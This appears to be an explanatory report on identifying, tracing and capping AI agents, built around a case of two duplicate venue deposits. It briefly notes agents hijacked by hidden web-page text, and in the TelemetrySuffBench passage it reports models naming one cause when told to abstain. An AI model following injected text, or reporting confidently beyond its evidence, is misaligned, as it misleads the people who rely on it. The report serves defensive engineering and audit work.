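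The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group is writing standards for the same purpose. Its Workload Identity Token ties a program's name to a public key, and the program signs each request with the matching private key. The signature described in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (2026) protects a request until it reaches its destination, even if equipment along the route decrypts the traffic to inspect or distribute it. The version that Salowey and Sheffer (2026) submitted in August was still a work in progress.

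A valid check here proves that the trust domain's issuer gave this name to the holder of this key. If the issuer did its job, a program matching the rule was running at the time. An agent's language model normally runs on the provider's computers, so the machine inspects only the harness and would not detect that the provider had swapped the model. The inspection would also miss a hijacking by hidden text on a web page, because that attack changes what the agent reads without changing its program files.

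Identifiers can also fail to distinguish running instances of the same software. Ten payment sub-agents running from the same software match the same rule and get the same name unless the firm adds something to distinguish them. Some harnesses run all their sub-agents inside a single program, so the operating system treats them as one workload. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups, in a joint session at the IETF's November meeting, discussed how loosely OAuth's identifiers have distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Flanagan doubts that every service needs to identify both. A website can often verify that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, and she worries that identifiers built for trust will let websites combine their records of one person's life.

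### Names and registries

A website that receives a signed request can follow the address in it, but an agent looking for another agent to hire has no request to start from. Registries are meant to fill this gap. The Agent Name Service, proposed in 2025, is modeled on the internet's Domain Name System, which turns a website's name into a network address. Under the proposal, a company registers its agent, a registration authority checks the application, and the agent receives a certificate for its public key. The agent's name includes its provider, function and version. Anyone who looks up the name gets a signed record with the agent's network address and certificate.

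A valid record proves that the registry accepted the registration and connected that key to that name. The record's value depends on how carefully someone checked the application, as was the case with TRUSTe's privacy certificates. The record identifies a product and version, so it would lead to the firm's booking agent but not to the run that paid twice. It also can't show who sent a particular request unless the sender signs with the registered key. Each sub-agent could be registered separately, but one that runs for ten minutes hardly needs an entry in a worldwide directory.

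Simpler lists would be enough for websites. Meunier and Major mention a registry format that lists only the addresses where agents publish their keys. The website fetches each key itself, so the list's owner cannot substitute a false one. At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, the session *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026) was still collecting use cases and requirements for finding agents.

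### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The underlying tools are mature, but most of the work specific to agents is unfinished. In the table, "individual" marks a draft that its authors submitted and no IETF group has adopted.

| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange, with the "act" entry | Published IETF standard, 2020 |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Published IETF standard, 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth protocol | Working-group draft since 1 September 2026 |
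| WIMSE signed requests | Working-group draft, latest version August 2026 |
| OAuth tokens bound to keys by HTTP signatures | Individual draft, July 2026 |
| Delegation across organisations | Individual draft of requirements, August 2026 |
| SPIFFE | Open specification, maintained outside the IETF |
| Agent Name Service | Proposal, 2025 |

In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes a series of online meetings in September and October at which the OAuth working group asked whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. She warns that the group has not necessarily accepted a proposal just because it is on the agenda. Many specialists would rather extend what exists than start again. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that an official of NIST, the US standards agency,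 found the same balance of opinion in a consultation that drew about 650 responses.

The effort closest to the problem of the two deposits is *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. In it, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 for a session that could lead to a new working group. Kühlewind argues that logs, tracing systems and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but no common method connects the user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions when these are spread across different organisations. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the session took place at the following meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November.

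Its IETF agenda ruled out presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of what a working group should cover. At the end of 2026, engineers were still settling the scope of a standard for tracing delegation, and adoption was several steps away. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, from a related session in July on protocols for communication between agents, record support for forming a group but not for its proposed scope.

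AUDIT may also be aiming for more than records can provide. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual draft from May, describes reconstructing the full chain "from user intent to execution". A record can include the employee's instruction to book a venue and pay the deposit. That instruction doesn't show whether she would have wanted a second deposit paid when the first venue was slow to answer, and she had probably never thought about it.

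Figures for adoption are scarce. Biometric Update reported in November 2026 that Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries and was growing by about 50 a week. This is a vendor's own count, and many of the entries are not AI agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026) is more independent. It documents 30 prominent agents, including their safety features, using public information and correspondence with developers. A survey of this kind can show which developers say their agents identify themselves, but not what share of requests to websites carry a valid signature.

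Websites need to know that share to decide how to treat unsigned requests. Meunier and Major say that most web requests are unsigned, and that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, a program or someone hiding their identity. A venue that rejected every unsigned request in 2026 would stop some anonymous agents, but it would also lose nearly all the people who wanted to book a room.

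## What must a log record to show which agent did what?

A valid signature shows the venue whose agent sent a payment, but not what led the agent to send it. To find that out, somebody needs records of the earlier steps and a way to tell which step led to which. Suppose the firm had logged the venue booking like this:

| Task | Step | Parent step | Time | Agent instance | Authority used | Tool called | Result | Cost |
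|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 881 | 1 | none | 14:00:05 | booking-7 | Employee's approval | Start a sub-agent | search-1 starts | £0.02 |
| 881 | 2 | 1 | 14:00:09 | search-1 | Search only | Web browser | Venues A and B are free | £0.31 |
| 881 | 3 | 2 | 14:06:40 | booking-7 | Employee's approval | Start a sub-agent | payment-2 starts, with an order to pay A | £0.02 |
| 881 | 4 | 3 | 14:07:02 | payment-2 | Token for venue A | Card form | No confirmation within a minute | £0.03, and perhaps a £900 deposit |
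| 881 | 5 | 4 | 14:08:14 | booking-7 | Employee's approval | Message to payment-2 | Order to pay B | £0.02 |
| 881 | 6 | 5 | 14:08:21 | payment-2 | Token for venue B | Card form | Confirmed | £0.03, and an £850 deposit |

The task number separates these six records, which together form a trace, from everything else the firm's agents did that afternoon. The parent column gives the step that prompted each one, so an investigator can work backwards from the second deposit. The agent that entered the card number (step 6) was following booking-7's order to pay (step 5), which booking-7 gave because venue A had not confirmed in time (step 4).

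If the log didn't record the parent of step 5, the investigator would still know that payment-2 paid both venues and that booking-7 ordered the second payment, but she couldn't tell what booking-7 was reacting to. It may have given up on venue A, or it may have planned to hold two venues and cancel one later. The times wouldn't help, because step 5 comes after step 4 either way. In the first case, the firm should change how its agents treat slow websites, and in the second, it should change its instructions.

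### Distributed tracing

Engineers developed this technique, distributed tracing, for large websites where one click can trigger requests to dozens of programs. Each program writes a record called a span, which has a start time, an end time, its own number and its parent's number. Under a web standard called Trace Context, each request carries an extra line with the trace's number and the number of the span that sent it. The receiving program keeps the trace number, records the sender's span as the parent, and gives its own span a new number. Anyone who later collects the spans can use these numbers to put them back together, so nobody has to watch the whole system.

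In ordinary tracing, the parent is whichever operation made the call, which doesn't quite suit agents. Step 4 didn't call step 5; payment-2 returned a result, and booking-7's language model read it along with the rest of the conversation and produced a new order. A standard tracing tool would probably record both payments as children of booking-7's run, without a link from step 5 to step 4. Developers can add links between spans, but they have to write the code and decide which of the many things the model had read counts as the prompt for its order.

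### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and exchanging such records, has conventions for generative AI that give records and their fields common names, so that one company's software can read another's logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists records for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A separate type covers a single call to a language model. In the venue case, starting payment-2 would produce an "invoke agent" record, and filling in the card form would produce an "execute tool" record. The firm would probably have to add the "authority used" column itself.

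The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens (text a model generates while working towards its answer). Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. The conventions were still marked "Development", and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. A firm that adopts them should therefore record which version its software follows, or its logs may become hard to compare from one year to the next.

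Version 1.41 split the "invoke agent" record into a "client" record, for calls to an agent that runs elsewhere, and an "internal" record, for an agent that runs inside the same program. If the firm had used another company's payment agent, the firm's client record would show only the request and the reply. The steps in between would be in the other company's log, and the firm could connect them to its own record only if that company had kept the trace number.

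A trace number also doesn't prove that anybody delegated anything. Kurtz and Krawiecka say that delegation through Google's A2A protocol lacks accountability that outsiders can verify cryptographically. They describe a model, ARIA, that would record each handover between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship. The firm would need both this record and a trace, because a record that booking-7 passed on its authority doesn't explain why it did so.

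The conventions' default settings leave out much of what an investigator would want. According to a course page, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, logging software should not capture a model's inputs and outputs unless someone turns this on. That protects private data, but the record of step 5 would then show only that booking-7 called its model and sent a message.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much such omissions matter. They generated 312 traces in which a team of software components had to update one record. In 216 of these traces, they made one component choose the wrong record, a mistake that took effect only several steps later. Five language models read each trace in six versions with different fields removed. With the full trace, the models found the faulty step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With only generic OpenTelemetry fields, they almost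 always noticed that something had failed but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases, they blamed the step that updated the wrong record. In the venue case, that would be like blaming payment-2 because it filled in the form.

OpenTelemetry may still be able to support an investigation, because Zhu and Pu chose a conservative set of fields and a firm can turn on the recording of messages. Without the content of the faulty decision, every model's accuracy fell to zero, but this was partly because of the study's design. The faulty traces were built in pairs that became identical once that content was removed, so no reader could have told them apart. However, the same pattern appeared in 218 traces of failures that nobody had planted. The models found the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of the full traces and in none of the redacted ones.

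Zhu and Pu also tested models on traces that fitted two different origins equally well, and told them to abstain in such cases. On the more detailed of these traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases. A firm that asks a model to read its logs therefore can't treat a confident answer as evidence that the logs support it.

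### Joining the logs of several companies

The other companies' records can fill gaps in the firm's trace. The model provider's copy of what booking-7's model read and wrote helps if the firm's software shortened the text or somebody doubts the firm's account. Only venue A's log can show when its website accepted the payment.

These logs are easiest to join when two companies record the same number. A model provider can return a request number with each reply, and the firm can store it beside the step. The venue's website will probably ignore a trace number, but it will issue a booking reference. The bank has neither number, so the investigator must match its entries by payee, amount and approximate time. That works for two deposits of different sizes, but it would work badly for a firm whose agents make hundreds of identical payments a day. A shared number doesn't prove that two entries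 are connected, since a careless or dishonest sender can copy somebody else's trace number into a request.

Timestamps can fill some of the gaps, but computer clocks disagree. Suppose venue A's log shows that it emailed a confirmation at 14:08:25, eleven seconds after booking-7 ordered the second payment. It looks as if the venue was simply too late. To check, the investigator compares an earlier exchange that both sides logged:

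- The firm sent the card form at 14:07:02 by its own clock.
- The venue received it at 14:07:19 by the venue's clock.
- The venue sent back a "processing" page at 14:07:20 by the venue's clock.
- The firm received that page at 14:07:05 by its own clock.

The form seems to have taken 17 seconds to arrive, while the page seems to have arrived 15 seconds before it was sent. If both journeys took equally long, the venue's clock is ahead by the average of the two figures:

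$$\frac{(14{:}07{:}19 - 14{:}07{:}02) + (14{:}07{:}20 - 14{:}07{:}05)}{2} = \frac{17 + 15}{2} = 16 \text{ seconds}$$

The exchange took three seconds by the firm's clock, and the venue spent one of them preparing the page. The request and reply therefore spent two seconds in transit altogether, so the estimate can be wrong by at most one second in either direction. The venue sent the confirmation at about 14:08:09 by the firm's clock, five seconds before booking-7 ordered the second payment, so it wasn't too late. But the venue sent it to an inbox that booking-7 may never have checked.

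### Detail, sampling and retention

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that a log can hold anything from brief summaries to every action. As with agent cards, more detail is more useful but costs more and exposes more about the user. They suggest that some logs might record only actions above a certain level of significance. This would work poorly in the venue case, because a log of payments alone would keep steps 4 and 6 but omit step 5, the two-penny message that contained the mistake.

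Sampling saves storage by keeping only some of the records. If the firm kept each record with a probability of one in ten, the chance of keeping all six would be one in a million. Tracing software usually avoids this by keeping or dropping whole traces, which raises the chance to one in ten. It can also wait until a task ends and keep every trace that contains an error. That rule would have dropped task 881, because its last entry was "Confirmed". A rule to keep every task involving a payment would have kept it.

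Another way to limit exposure is to store the messages outside the trace and put only a reference to them in each span, as the course page on the conventions recommends. The firm could then show its engineers the order of events without showing them the employee's correspondence, and could delete the messages sooner. Once the messages are deleted, though, the trace is again no better than the cut-down versions that Zhu and Pu tested.

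Where the law doesn't set a retention period, the firm has to guess how long a mistake might go unnoticed. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone, because its effects can be delayed. Suppliers, however, have reasons to delete logs sooner. The same paper reports that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept logs for 72 hours. The firm noticed its two deposits after two days, so with that option it would have had one day left to request the logs.

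### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Whoever stores a log can usually edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same one. The software computes a fingerprint for each record from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

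$$h_1 = H(r_1), \qquad h_n = H(r_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the text of record *n*, $H$ is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the texts end to end. Suppose a manager later changes the record of step 5 so that the employee appears to have ordered the second payment. The new text does not match $h_5$. If he replaces $h_5$, $h_6$ stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

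He could still recompute every fingerprint from step 5 onwards and produce a consistent false log. The firm can prevent this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. The auditor doesn't need to see the records. In a dispute, she recomputes the chain and compares the result with the fingerprint she received at the time. If the firm sends one every hour, the manager has at most an hour to change the log unnoticed.

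A matching chain shows that nobody altered the stored records after the auditor received the fingerprint. It does not show that the firm recorded every action or that the first entry was true. If payment-2 had also paid through a tool that wrote no log entry, the chain would still match. It would also match if the harness had written "employee's approval" in step 1 when nobody had approved anything. The bank's records are a better check for missing payments because the firm doesn't write them.

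### Finding the fault in a complete log

Even if the firm has all six records, complete and unaltered, someone still has to decide which step was the mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which report an error where it occurs. An agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction, with later steps allowed to adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. Responsibility for the two deposits is still arguable under this definition. Correcting booking-7's order at step 5 would have prevented the second payment. But if payment-2 had reported at step 4 that the payment was "processing" instead of unconfirmed, booking-7 might have waited.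 The decisive mistake is therefore payment-2's if its report counts as a mistake, and booking-7's if the report fairly described what payment-2 saw.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed tasks by 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same job. It was best at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5% accuracy) and best at finding the step when it checked one step at a time (14.2%). On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing. On the longest logs, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

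Newer models and methods do better. *CoLFA*, from November 2026, traces back from the final result, following handovers between agents and details, such as numbers, that recur in several steps. It gives the model those steps in detail and the rest in outline. In effect, it infers likely parent links from the text. Without this selection of steps, accuracy fell in all four of the paper's main tests.

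| Test | Model reading the log | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best 2025 results | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, whole log at once, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When, *CoLFA*, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, *CoLFA*, 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 figures average tests with and without the correct answer to the original task, while the 2026 tests on Who&When always supplied it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people investigating real failures often don't have that answer. LongRCA, a newer collection of 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, withholds it. The tests of *CoLFA* on LongRCA used only two smaller models, so a stronger one might score higher. Long logs still seem to be a serious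 problem, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in only 2 of the 58 longer Who&When logs when it read the whole log at once.

These scores are high enough to suggest where a person should look first, but too low to settle who pays for a venue. Zhang and colleagues found, however, that their methods, though unreliable on single failures, correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across a set of logs. A firm could use that to decide which agent to fix.

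A deeper objection to scoring models this way is that whether a mistake was decisive depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the Who&When experts judged that by reading the logs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads a finished log cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the agent to a saved point, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting it continue. Who&When Pro, a successor to the benchmark, comes closer to this. It was built by replaying recorded tasks up to a chosen step, inserting one error and letting the agents continue, which produced 12,326 labelled failures with known origins. However, the files can reveal which errors were inserted. *BLADE* (2026), which presents another fault-finding method,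 had to remove data that showed where the errors were.

Restoring an agent exactly can require saving the position of the random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and the saved files left out that position. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the position as well removed every difference. The final scores did not change in any of these tests, and no language model took part, so nobody yet knows how often such a flaw would lead an investigator to the wrong conclusion.

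The firm could test the explanation for the second deposit, though few firms would go to that trouble over £850. It would need a saved copy of booking-7 from just before step 5 and a stand-in for the venues' websites. Because a language model doesn't always give the same answer, the firm would run the copy many times with payment-2's original report and many times with the word "processing" instead. If booking-7 ordered the second payment much more often after the original report, the report's wording was part of the cause.

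## How are tokens, compute and money counted and capped for each agent?

The firm's log lists a cost of £0.31 for search-1's discovery that venues A and B were free. The model provider counted the tokens in search-1's calls and returned the count with each reply. The firm's program then multiplied the count by a price and recorded the result beside search-1's name. The provider saw only the firm's API key, so the log's total would have matched the bill even if the program had recorded the wrong agent.

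Each of the other resources has its own meter, and most of these meters can't identify an agent instance without help from the firm.

| Resource | Who measures it | What the meter can usually tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model provider | Accounts, API keys and models |
| Processor time and memory | The operating system of the machine where the tools run | Groups of programs, often with everything an agent runs in one group |
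| Machine hours | The cloud company | Rented machines and customer accounts |
| Calls | A gateway, which is a program that passes on all the firm's calls | Whatever key or label each call carries |
| Purchases | The bank or payment service | Cards, accounts and wallets |

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets customers break down their token use by API key, workspace, model and several other categories, but not by agent instance, in intervals as short as a minute. Anthropic has a separate report for Claude Code, its programming agent. The example in *get claude code usage report* shows 15 sessions in one day under one person's email address, without separating them. A firm can get finer figures by giving each agent its own key. This is easy for an agent that runs all year, but for sub-agents that last ten minutes the firm would need software to create and withdraw the keys.

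Linux, the operating system on most rented machines, counts processor time and memory through control groups. It sorts running programs into a tree of groups and can measure and limit each one (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, *AgentCgroup*, 2026). Existing controls set one policy for a whole container, the sealed-off environment in which an agent's tools run. *AgentCgroup* recorded 144 programming tasks and found this too coarse. In the most extreme task, average memory use was 264 megabytes, but one burst reached 4,060, and the container's total would not show which tool call was responsible. The paper proposes a separate group for each tool call. *TideSand* (2026) adapted the paper's controller for comparison, but the adapted version could not create those groups inside TideSand's containers, so it metered each container as a whole. *AgentCgroup* also found that tools and start-up took 55%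 to 60% of the time needed for a task, which a token count does not measure.

A correct token count for each agent can still hide which agent caused the cost. If booking-7 sends payment-2 a long summary of everything search-1 found, the provider counts the summary as input to payment-2's call. According to *Total Cost of Agency* (2026), widely used tracing tools report a call's input tokens as one number, which hides the cost of text added from memory. The paper's method uses the provider's own tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) to count the added text separately. This is free and adds about ten milliseconds per step. The firm would then know how much the summary cost but still have to decide whether to charge the agent that wrote it or the agent that read it.

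### Checking a balance and reserving from it

Suppose five sub-agents share a budget with 10,000 tokens left, and each starts an 8,000-token call at the same moment. If each only checks the balance first, all five calls go ahead, because tokens aren't deducted until the replies arrive. By then the sub-agents have used 40,000 tokens.

Reservation prevents this by taking the money out first, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card and later charges the actual bill:

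1. Before a call, the program works out the most that the call could use.
2. It checks that the budget covers this amount and subtracts it, in one step that no other sub-agent can interrupt.
3. The call runs.
4. The program replaces the reserved amount with the measured one and returns the difference to the budget. This is called settlement.

The first sub-agent to reserve now leaves 2,000 tokens in the budget, so the program refuses the other four. If the call turns out to use 6,500 tokens, settlement returns 1,500, and the balance rises to 3,500. At every moment, the amounts already spent and the amounts still on hold together stay within the original budget $B$:

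$$\sum_{\text{finished calls}} c_i + \sum_{\text{running calls}} r_j \le B$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount a finished call used, and $r_j$ is the amount reserved for a running call. The cap therefore holds as long as no call uses more than its reservation.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a smaller version of this with three sub-agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. When the sub-agents only checked the balance, all three calls ran and cost 69 units, exceeding the cap in all 30 trials. When the program instead reserved 31 units for each call, only one call ran in each trial and the cap always held. Two calls would have cost 46 units, which was within the budget, but reserving for both would have taken 62.

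Programs often reserve too much in this way because nobody knows the length of a reply in advance. The program can set a maximum length and reserve enough for that, but most replies are shorter. Khan's default estimate was about six times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Estimates that used the provider's tokeniser were almost exact but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

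Settlement is harder when a connection breaks after the program has sent a call, because the firm may not know whether the provider ran it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents that releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the system counts the full reserved amount as used. This protects the cap, but the record may then include tokens that nobody used. Zhang warns that the system's counters do not represent the provider's billing or the money spent.

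### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) proposes a more general way to set limits. It opens with a reported case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. All eight agent frameworks it compares (software packages for building agents) could limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none had a cost budget or a rule for dividing one among sub-agents.

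An agent contract sets out a task's inputs, outputs, permitted tools, success criteria and limits. The limits form a resource vector, a list with one entry for each resource. Search-1's list might allow 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds of work and $5 of outside spending, along with a time limit of 20 minutes. Search-1 breaks the contract if it exceeds any of these limits.

Utilisation is the amount used divided by the amount budgeted. To show how close an agent is to its nearest limit, Ye and Tan take the largest of these fractions, including the one for time:

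$$\text{utilisation}(t) = \max\left(\frac{t - t_{\text{start}}}{\tau},\ \max_i \frac{c_i(t)}{b_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time allowed, $c_i(t)$ is the amount of resource $i$ used so far, and $b_i$ is its budget. If search-1 has used 6 of its 20 minutes, 40,000 of its 100,000 tokens and 45 of its 50 calls, the fractions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Its utilisation is the largest of these, 0.9. With a warning threshold of 80%, the firm would already have received a warning, although search-1 has 60% of its tokens left.

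When an agent shares its budget with sub-agents, the conservation rule requires their combined use to stay within the total for every resource:

$$\sum_j c_j^{(r)} \le B^{(r)} \quad \text{for every resource } r$$

Before dividing the budget, the agent holds back a buffer, typically 10% to 15%. Suppose booking-7 has 100,000 tokens, keeps 10,000 as a buffer and expects the search to need twice as much as the payment. It gives 60,000 to search-1 and 30,000 to payment-2. If search-1 finishes after using 45,000, the unused 15,000 brings the buffer to 25,000, which payment-2 can draw on if it runs short.

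Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system gets a call's token count only after the call ends, so it can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one from going over budget. In a test on 50 research topics, with the work divided among three agents, they report no violations of the conservation rule. The test checked that the budgets handed out did not add up to more than the total, but it did not require each agent to stay within its own budget. In one run, the system stopped an agent that had already used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000.

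In another test, agents wrote and corrected code for 70 programming problems. Agents with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem and solved 52.9% of the problems, while agents without contracts used 34,606 and solved 60.0%. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant. The contracts capped use at 50,000 tokens, but they also halved the permitted number of rounds and told the agents how much budget remained. Average use was far below 50,000 tokens, so the cap can hardly have mattered, and the saving probably came from the limit on rounds and the budget reminders.

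Agent libOS enforces a shared limit by counting each agent's use against its own budget and those of its ancestors (the agent that started it, the agent that started that one, and so on). If payment-2 uses 8,000 tokens, the system subtracts 8,000 from payment-2's budget and 8,000 from booking-7's. The firm can see what each sub-agent used and what each branch of the work used in total. Adding all the counters together would count payment-2's tokens twice.

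Concordat, a Python library, transfers allowance from one agent to another when the first hands over work. If booking-7 has 100,000 tokens and gives payment-2 30,000, booking-7 keeps 70,000 however many payment-2 uses, so the two agents can't both use the same tokens. A sub-agent also can't have an unlimited budget for something that is limited for its parent. But booking-7 might run out while payment-2 holds tokens it will never need.

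*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) discloses two accounting faults in version 0.0.3 of the library. The library accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100,000 tokens that gave a sub-agent minus 5,000 would have ended up with 105,000. The programs that ran the agents also failed to enforce a dollar budget that had reached zero. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults, but these programs still have no information on model prices. The firm's software therefore has to report each dollar amount, and a dollar budget will never run out if no amounts are reported. The paper's experiments tested whether agents obtained a customer's consent before changing an airline booking, so they provide no evidence on how well the budgets work.

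### A catalogue of 63 overruns

The best evidence on how budgets fail in practice is Khan's June 2026 catalogue. Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (users' marks of approval) and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Searches for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" found 167 candidate reports, and Khan kept 110. Khan classed 63 of them as confirmed overruns, each backed by a quotation from the report. The rest were 28 gaps acknowledged by project maintainers, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

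Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

| Kind of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| An agent keeps repeating a step | 27 |
| The software does not show costs properly | 22 |
| The text sent with each call keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The software has no budget feature | 12 |
| Costs multiply when an agent delegates to several others | 11 |
| The software silently drops settings meant for the provider | 6 |
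| Images or other media use far more tokens than expected | 6 |

The numbers in this table are rough. A second person classified the entries independently and agreed closely with Khan on the type of report (0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on the kind of failure (0.44).

The largest reported loss was about $2,150, from a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in the step that shortens its history. In one project, the problem was the component meant to observe the agent, which could send up to two million tokens in a single call.

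Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is not very surprising, because people rarely file fault reports about money they didn't lose. Khan also searched specifically for overruns, in public, English-language projects, so the catalogue shows that they recur but not how common they are. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular projects chosen without budget-related keywords and found possible cases in 12. Only one person classified those cases, often from a title and a first comment.

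Khan's remedy is a Rust library that makes the reservation before each call and lets a program give a budget away but not copy it. If a programmer lets two sub-agents use the same budget without protection, the program will not compile. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4, an agent repeated a failing step under a cap of two cents. Five common arrangements exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never exceeded it. The runs were close to identical because Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so they amount to little more than one observation for each arrangement. The library also had no violations in a further 160 runs, most of them with varying randomness.

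For a single agent, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library when given the same cost estimates. The advantage came from reserving budget before the call, and the library mainly helps prevent programmers from forgetting to do this properly when several sub-agents share a budget. None of the 21 projects uses Rust, but Khan connected the library to one Rust framework, where it ran 22 of 40 tasks under a five-cent cap, refused the other 18 and left almost a fifth of the money unspent.

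The guarantee also requires that prices stay fixed during the session and that the provider report usage truthfully and respect the maximum length set for a reply. Khan says this last condition fails for reasoning models, which generate hidden text before answering. Providers charge for that text, but the maximum does not limit it. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit and the library as a backup.

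### Caps at the provider, in the firm's program and at the bank

A cap that the provider enforces is the hardest to evade, because every call must pass through the provider's computers. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts models, can cut off access when a session reaches its spending limit. According to Khan, Bedrock cannot enforce separate budgets for agents within one session or add up spending across several providers. In the venue case, a provider's cap on the shared key would stop all the firm's agents, not only a runaway search-1.

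A cap in the firm's own program can limit each instance separately and cover several providers, but it works only if every call goes through that program. A tool that has its own copy of the API key can call the provider directly, and the program won't count that call.

A gateway closes that gap if it alone holds the provider's key. But Khan found that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, compared spending with the budget only after each call returned, so it let one call go over budget before refusing the next. Limits on the number of turns were even less reliable because they count calls regardless of length. In the worst case, spending reached almost 14 times the cap. A firm could reasonably set a small budget for each instance in its own program and a larger one at the provider in case that program fails.

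Purchases need their own limit, since a budget for model tokens would not have stopped either deposit. The employee's access token allows deposits of up to £2,000, but that figure doesn't go down as the agent spends. Venue A can check that £900 is within the limit and venue B can check the same for £850, but neither can see the other's deposit. Only the authorisation server or the service that moves the money can keep a running total.

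Some payment schemes track that total by giving the agent a wallet. Khan describes one, ATXP, in which a gateway returns "402 Payment Required", a standard web error code, once the wallet is empty. With £1,000 in its wallet, payment-2 could have paid venue A's deposit but not venue B's. With £2,000, it could have paid both, and the limit would not have prevented the mistake. Unlike a shared company card, separate wallets also give the firm a record of each agent's purchases. None of these meters counts what other people spend because of the agent.

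### Can anyone check the provider's count?

Every token budget described so far relies on a count from the company that charges for the tokens. Customers can check part of that count against the text they sent and received, but they can't check hidden reasoning this way. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that customers pay for these tokens as output but cannot see them through the API. The paper's sample request used 2,624 hidden reasoning tokens.

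*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could exploit this by overstating the number of tokens or, in a service that runs agents, the number of calls. Researchers then proposed audits that would keep the reasoning secret. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to fingerprints of the hidden text, and an outside auditor tests whether the text is relevant to the answer. The method in *Predictive Auditing* uses the question and the answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that are far from the estimate.

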